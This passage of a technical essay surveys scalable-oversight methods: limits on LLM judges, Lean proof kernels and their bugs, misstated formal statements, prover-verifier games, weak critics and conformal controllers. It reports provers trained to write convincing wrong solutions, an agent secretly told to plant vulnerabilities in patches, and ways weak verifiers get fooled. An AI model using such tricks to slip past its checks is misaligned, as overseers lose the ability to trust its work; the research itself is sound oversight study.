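An example shows why the limit is so low. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. Out of 100 answers, ten are wrong, and the judge makes ten mistakes. At best, it catches all ten wrong answers and wrongly flags ten good ones, so half of its flags are false alarms. In that case, the squared correlation is 0.44, which gives $\tau = 1.8$, so 1,000 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are worth at most 1,800 human labels alone.

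In experiments, the savings were often smaller. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B to judge other models' answers on MMLU. The savings factor stayed below 2 except when the strongest judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using a judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the factor, but it still stayed below 2 when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

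The theorem covers estimates of a model's average score from randomly sampled answers that are either good or bad. It does not limit how well a judge can choose between two answers or flag a dangerous one. It also assumes that nothing is known in advance about the judge's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate, which could help if a developer has reliable information about those rates from another source.

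The limit also rises if judging is easier than the task. For the estimate above, Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with $\epsilon$ times as many mistakes as the evaluated model, where $\epsilon$ is at most 1, can make each human label worth up to $2/\epsilon$ labels. With half as many mistakes, the limit is 4, and with a tenth as many, it is 20. They say this could happen when an answer is much easier to check than to produce, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialized evaluator. A small verifier could then make most of the human labels unnecessary even if it could not do the task itself.

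## When can specialization make up for being weaker?

A specialized verifier does not have to be as capable as the system it checks if its own task is simple enough. This can happen when an answer includes a proof that a program can verify, or when the stronger system learns to write solutions that a small verifier can follow. A weak model can also criticize an answer without giving a verdict, and several specialized models can split a question so that each judges only the part within its specialty.

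### Proofs that a program can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and its kernel is the part that checks them. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When a proof uses this function, the kernel confirms that the input is a proof of A. It checks every step this way, and the check doesn't depend on why the step is useful or how anyone thought of it. The kernel therefore applies the same test to a student's proof as to one written by a model far more capable than any mathematician.

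Other parts of Lean help people write proofs, but someone submitting a malicious proof could bypass them. The kernel therefore has to reject invalid steps on its own, as Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), points out in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for Lean. Roughly, the conjecture is that when many constraints must be satisfied at once, even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard to find (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). The day after the release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of OpenAI's new proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and described its new construction as "alien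 craziness". Lean's kernel can check the Lean version whether or not anyone understands the proof.

Proofs checked in Lean have a good record so far. OpenAI's release contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post. A sign error led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that by then several AI results without Lean certificates had needed retraction, but none with them had.

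The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and the kernel wrongly accepted it. An outdated version of nanoda, a separately written kernel, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after receiving a short demonstration of the problem. An AI system from OpenAI then helped find more bugs in the official kernel, and nanoda caught them all.

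*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels now included with Lean. Claude models wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved it consistent, assuming that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel but not in the compiler that builds it, so a translation of the kernel into another programming language provides a further check. Multiple kernels, like other combined checkers, help most when they don't share flaws. One of the four, lean4lean, copies part of the official kernel's design, so the July bug affected both, as de Moura explained in August. The current method of rechecking proofs with outside kernels also does not scale to 50 million lines, a length one proof already exceeds.

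### Does the formal statement match the claim?

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement is the one people care about. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$, $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the statement.

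A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The altered version in effect requires two primes $p$ and $q$ with

$$p + q - n = 0$$

for every even $n$ from 6 upward. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so $3 + 3 - 20$ equals 0, and the primes 3 and 3 work for every $n$. All six kernel checks accepted the proof, correctly, because it does prove the altered statement. An ordinary calculation over 999,998 even numbers found that 3 and 3 have the right sum for only one of them, the number 6.

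Reading the statement is usually much easier than judging the proof, but it can still take a lot of work. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom's system has proved in Lean, the essential definitions take about 5,600 lines. The Xena post says its writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the relevant definitions carefully, and it considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that the statement is right. A proof is reasonable evidence against accidental errors, since they would often make such an intricate theorem false. It offers less protection against a prover looking for an easier statement, as the Goldbach example shows.

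The Lean code may also prove only part of a paper's claim. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. For example, one paper proves Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only a corollary in the paper.

Even when the formal theorem matches the written one, the formal proof may follow a different argument. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. If the formal statement is right, the theorem still holds, but the Lean check does not establish that the written argument is correct. They also show that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text, so translation from prose will always need some outside judgment.

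### Training a stronger model to be checkable

Most answers are not formal proofs, but developers can train the stronger model to write them in a way that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this on grade-school maths with models from the GPT-4 family. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a small verifier scored them. The prompt gave the prover either a helpful role, in which the aim was a correct solution that convinced the verifier, or a misleading role, in which the aim was a convincing wrong one.

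Each round of the game had two steps:

1. Kirchner and colleagues trained a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The solutions came from the original prover and, in later rounds, from all the previous provers too.
2. They then trained the prover against this verifier by reinforcement learning, using problems that the verifier had not trained on.

Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The reward was

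$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

A wrong solution that scores 0.8 above average earns 0.8 in the misleading role and −0.8 in the helpful role. An unconvincing solution earns −1 in either role, even if it is correct. The next verifier trains on the new misleading solutions, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next. This resembles retraining a verifier on worthless answers, except that the prover keeps producing new ones.

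For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It reached the highest accuracy, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate. The helpful prover from the game solved more problems than the original model, and people could judge its solutions about as well as the original model's. The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness, and this gap is called the legibility tax.

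With this method, a verifier may benefit from being weaker than the prover, up to a point. The method worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to judge. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this is because a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, but they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

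Within the workable range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. When the researchers trained separate provers only to attack the verifiers, those with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack after the first round, within a limit of 8,000 training steps. Two of the three kinds of attack kept fooling verifiers with a thousandth of the compute until round 4.

The game requires problems with known answers, because both the verifier's training labels and the prover's rewards depend on them. It also trains a model to deceive. Wrong solutions from later rounds had subtler flaws, and people in a pilot study caught fewer of them. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this study had design problems. The helpful and misleading provers are the same model given different prompts, so developers would need some assurance that it stays in the helpful role.

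### Checks with a known chance of error

Later work has moved from training the prover to setting conditions under which a person can accept its claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a review in which a person makes a series of small checks. The person rejects the claim if a check fails and accepts it once enough have passed. Each check must have a known limit on how often a false claim can pass, whatever strategy the model uses.

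Matrix multiplication has a suitable check. Suppose a model claims that $AB = C$ for matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$. The checker picks a random list $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. If $C$ is wrong, the two results match at most half the time. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, one check takes about 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the usual way of multiplying them. A wrong product passes five independent checks at most $1/2^5$ of the time, or about 3%.

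If a person makes a mistake in 2% of checks, and every mistake lets a wrong product through, each check passes a wrong product at most 51% of the time, and all five checks pass it at most 3.5% of the time. But if every mistake on a correct product causes a rejection, a correct product passes all five checks only about 90% of the time ($0.98^5$). Adding more checks would catch more wrong products but also reject more correct ones.

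A learned verifier rarely meets the main condition, because a policy can search for answers that the verifier wrongly accepts. In the paper's simulations, which used a language model as the verifier, answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

### Criticism instead of a verdict

A person who can't tell whether a plan will work may still notice that it ignores the budget. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses weak models in this way. The strong model answers a question, the weak model criticizes the answer, and the strong model revises it. The weak model only has to suggest a useful direction, such as a condition to check, without misleading the strong model. It does not have to solve the problem or decide whether the answer is right.

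The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts. GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and AIME is a maths competition.

| | Strong model | Weak critic | One attempt, alone | One attempt, with critic | 16 attempts, alone | 16 attempts, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
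| GPQA Diamond | Phi-4, 14B | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| IFEval | Phi-4, 14B | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
| AIME | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

On AIME, the critic solves only 40% of the problems itself, yet the strong model does better with the critic's comments, though by just two problems out of 60. The gains are larger with 16 attempts, but a question then counts as solved if any attempt is right, so a user would still need a way to find the right one.

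Some of the improvement probably comes from having a second try. Jin and colleagues compared the revised answers with first answers, but not with answers that the strong model had revised without a critic. They also tested bad criticism by picking, where possible, a comment that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one and reusing it on other attempts at the same question. With these comments, the strong model still scored 68.3% on IFEval in one attempt, compared with 61.6% alone. On GPQA Diamond, the bad comments lowered the share of questions it solved in four attempts to 68.2%, from 74.7% without any comments.

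Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as though it had received useful criticism. For each question $x$, answer $y$ and critique $f$, training minimizes the difference between the model's next-token probabilities without the critique and with it:

$$\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\Big).$$

The probabilities with the critique serve as a fixed target. After each pass through the training questions, the strong model writes new answers and the critic comments on them, so the criticism stays relevant as the model's mistakes change.

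This raised the average score on IFEval from 61.6% to as much as 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, the score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% after six passes, then fell to 39.3% after ten. The gain is probably smaller than the peak suggests, because the peak was picked on the same questions used to report the result.

The training method also requires recognizing correct answers, which an overseer cannot do on problems beyond its ability. Jin and colleagues kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. Without that filter, the strong model could learn from misleading criticism. None of the critics was trained specifically to criticize, so the experiments show what a weaker model can contribute but not how much specialization would add.

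### Pooling narrow judgments

A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be able to rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2026) uses such judgments to measure an AI system's accuracy on questions that span several fields, without anyone knowing the full answers. Each judgment, called a complementary label, identifies one wrong option.

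Suppose an AI system answers 300 questions, each with four possible diagnoses and exactly one right answer. For each question, a specialist rules out one wrong diagnosis, and each of the three wrong ones is equally likely to be the one ruled out. If the system has accuracy $A$, it picks the ruled-out diagnosis with probability

$$q = \frac{1-A}{3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = 1 - 3q.$$

If the system picked a ruled-out diagnosis on 20 of the 300 questions, then $q$ is about 6.7% and the estimated accuracy is 80%. That accuracy implies about 60 mistakes, of which the specialists directly exposed 20.

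These labels carry less information than full answers. With $K$ options, the number of complementary labels needed to match the precision of one ordinary label is

$$\frac{K - 2 + A}{A}.$$

In the example, one full answer is worth $2.8/0.8 = 3.5$ judgments, so the 300 judgments are worth about 86 full answers. With ten options and the same accuracy, one full answer would be worth 11 judgments. Collecting judgments can still be worthwhile if no expert can give full answers. The paper also combines a few ordinary labels with many complementary ones, and uses the weak labels to improve an AI system built from several cooperating parts.

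The estimate depends on how the specialists choose what to rule out. If they tend to rule out obviously wrong diagnoses, the system will rarely have picked them, and its accuracy will look too high. If it never picks a ruled-out diagnosis, it will look perfect. The simple formula also assumes that the specialists are always right, and it estimates only average accuracy, not whether any one diagnosis is correct.

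### Making the system more cautious after mistakes

Weak overseers can also influence what a stronger system does without approving or rejecting each action. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Overman and Bayati have several overseers score each action that an agent proposes, along with a safe default $a_0$, such as doing nothing. The agent then takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

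$$U(a) - \lambda \sum_{i} \big|q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)\big|,$$

where $U(a)$ is the agent's own estimate of how useful the action is and $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$. The overseers do not have to agree on what is best. An action loses points when their scores for it differ from their scores for the default, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much this matters.

Suppose a proposed action has a usefulness of 1.0 and the default has a usefulness of 0.25. Ten overseers each give the two scores that differ by 0.2, so the differences add up to 2. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the proposed action is worth $1.0 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.6$, so the agent takes it. With $\lambda = 0.4$, it is worth $1.0 - 0.4 \times 2 = 0.2$, which is less than 0.25, so the agent falls back on the default.

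A conformal method sets $\lambda$. Such methods use observed errors to keep the long-run error rate near a chosen target, without assumptions about which cases will come next. After each action,

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \eta(\ell - \alpha),$$

where $\ell$ is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 if it did not, $\alpha$ is the target rate of harm and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.3$, one harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and each safe one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions cancel out one harmful action, so the weight stays level when 5% of actions cause harm. If harm is more frequent, $\lambda$ rises until the agent chooses the default more often.

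Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software issues. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and the patch with the least effort was the safe default. About half the time, Sonnet had secret instructions to put a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 saw each patch and four random files from the project, then scored the patch.

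| | Vulnerable patches deployed | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept harm close to or below the target, but the overseers' judgment seems to have added little. Choosing the most thorough patch for a random 9% of issues, and the default for the rest, would also deploy vulnerable code about 5% of the time. This random choice would solve about 13.5% of issues, only two or three fewer out of 300 than the method solved. The guarantee on harm comes from the feedback rule. Better overseers would let the agent do more useful work at the same level of harm.

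The overseers appear to have helped more in a text-based game that records ethical violations. With a target of 15%, the rate of violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%. The agent's average reward was 55.5, about the same as the 54.0 it earned without oversight, while always choosing the safest action earned 35.0.

In both experiments, the controller received information about harm right after each action. In real use, a vulnerability might go unnoticed for months, and until someone found it, the rule would count the patch as safe and become slightly less cautious. Overman and Bayati prove that their guarantee survives limited delays and random errors in the feedback, but the proof does not cover harm that nobody ever discovers. They also acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes, since it controls an average rate and may adjust only after the harm has happened.

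### Tasks that fit none of these arrangements

No kernel can check advice on whether a city should charge drivers to enter its center, because "should" has no agreed formal definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* explicitly excludes statements without a definite truth value. Without known answers, developers can't label examples for a prover-verifier game or confirm that a critique led to a better answer. An economist and a traffic engineer could each reject one proposal, but their judgments would not yield an accuracy score, because the possible policies do not form a fixed list with one right answer. The effects of a charge might take years to appear and would be hard to separate from other changes in the city. Leaving the roads as they are also has drawbacks, so it isn't a safe default.

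Open-ended research has similar problems. Lean can confirm a theorem but not that the theorem was worth proving. An experiment may have correct code and sound statistics but be designed to answer an unhelpful question, and researchers in the field may take years to recognize that.

Narrow checkers can still examine parts of such work, such as the arithmetic in a traffic forecast or whether a claim matches the study it cites. But a report whose parts are all accurate can still mislead if, for example, it leaves out how the charge affects low-paid commuters. A weak critic might point out the omission, and the stronger system could then revise its advice. Someone would still have to decide whether the new version was better.
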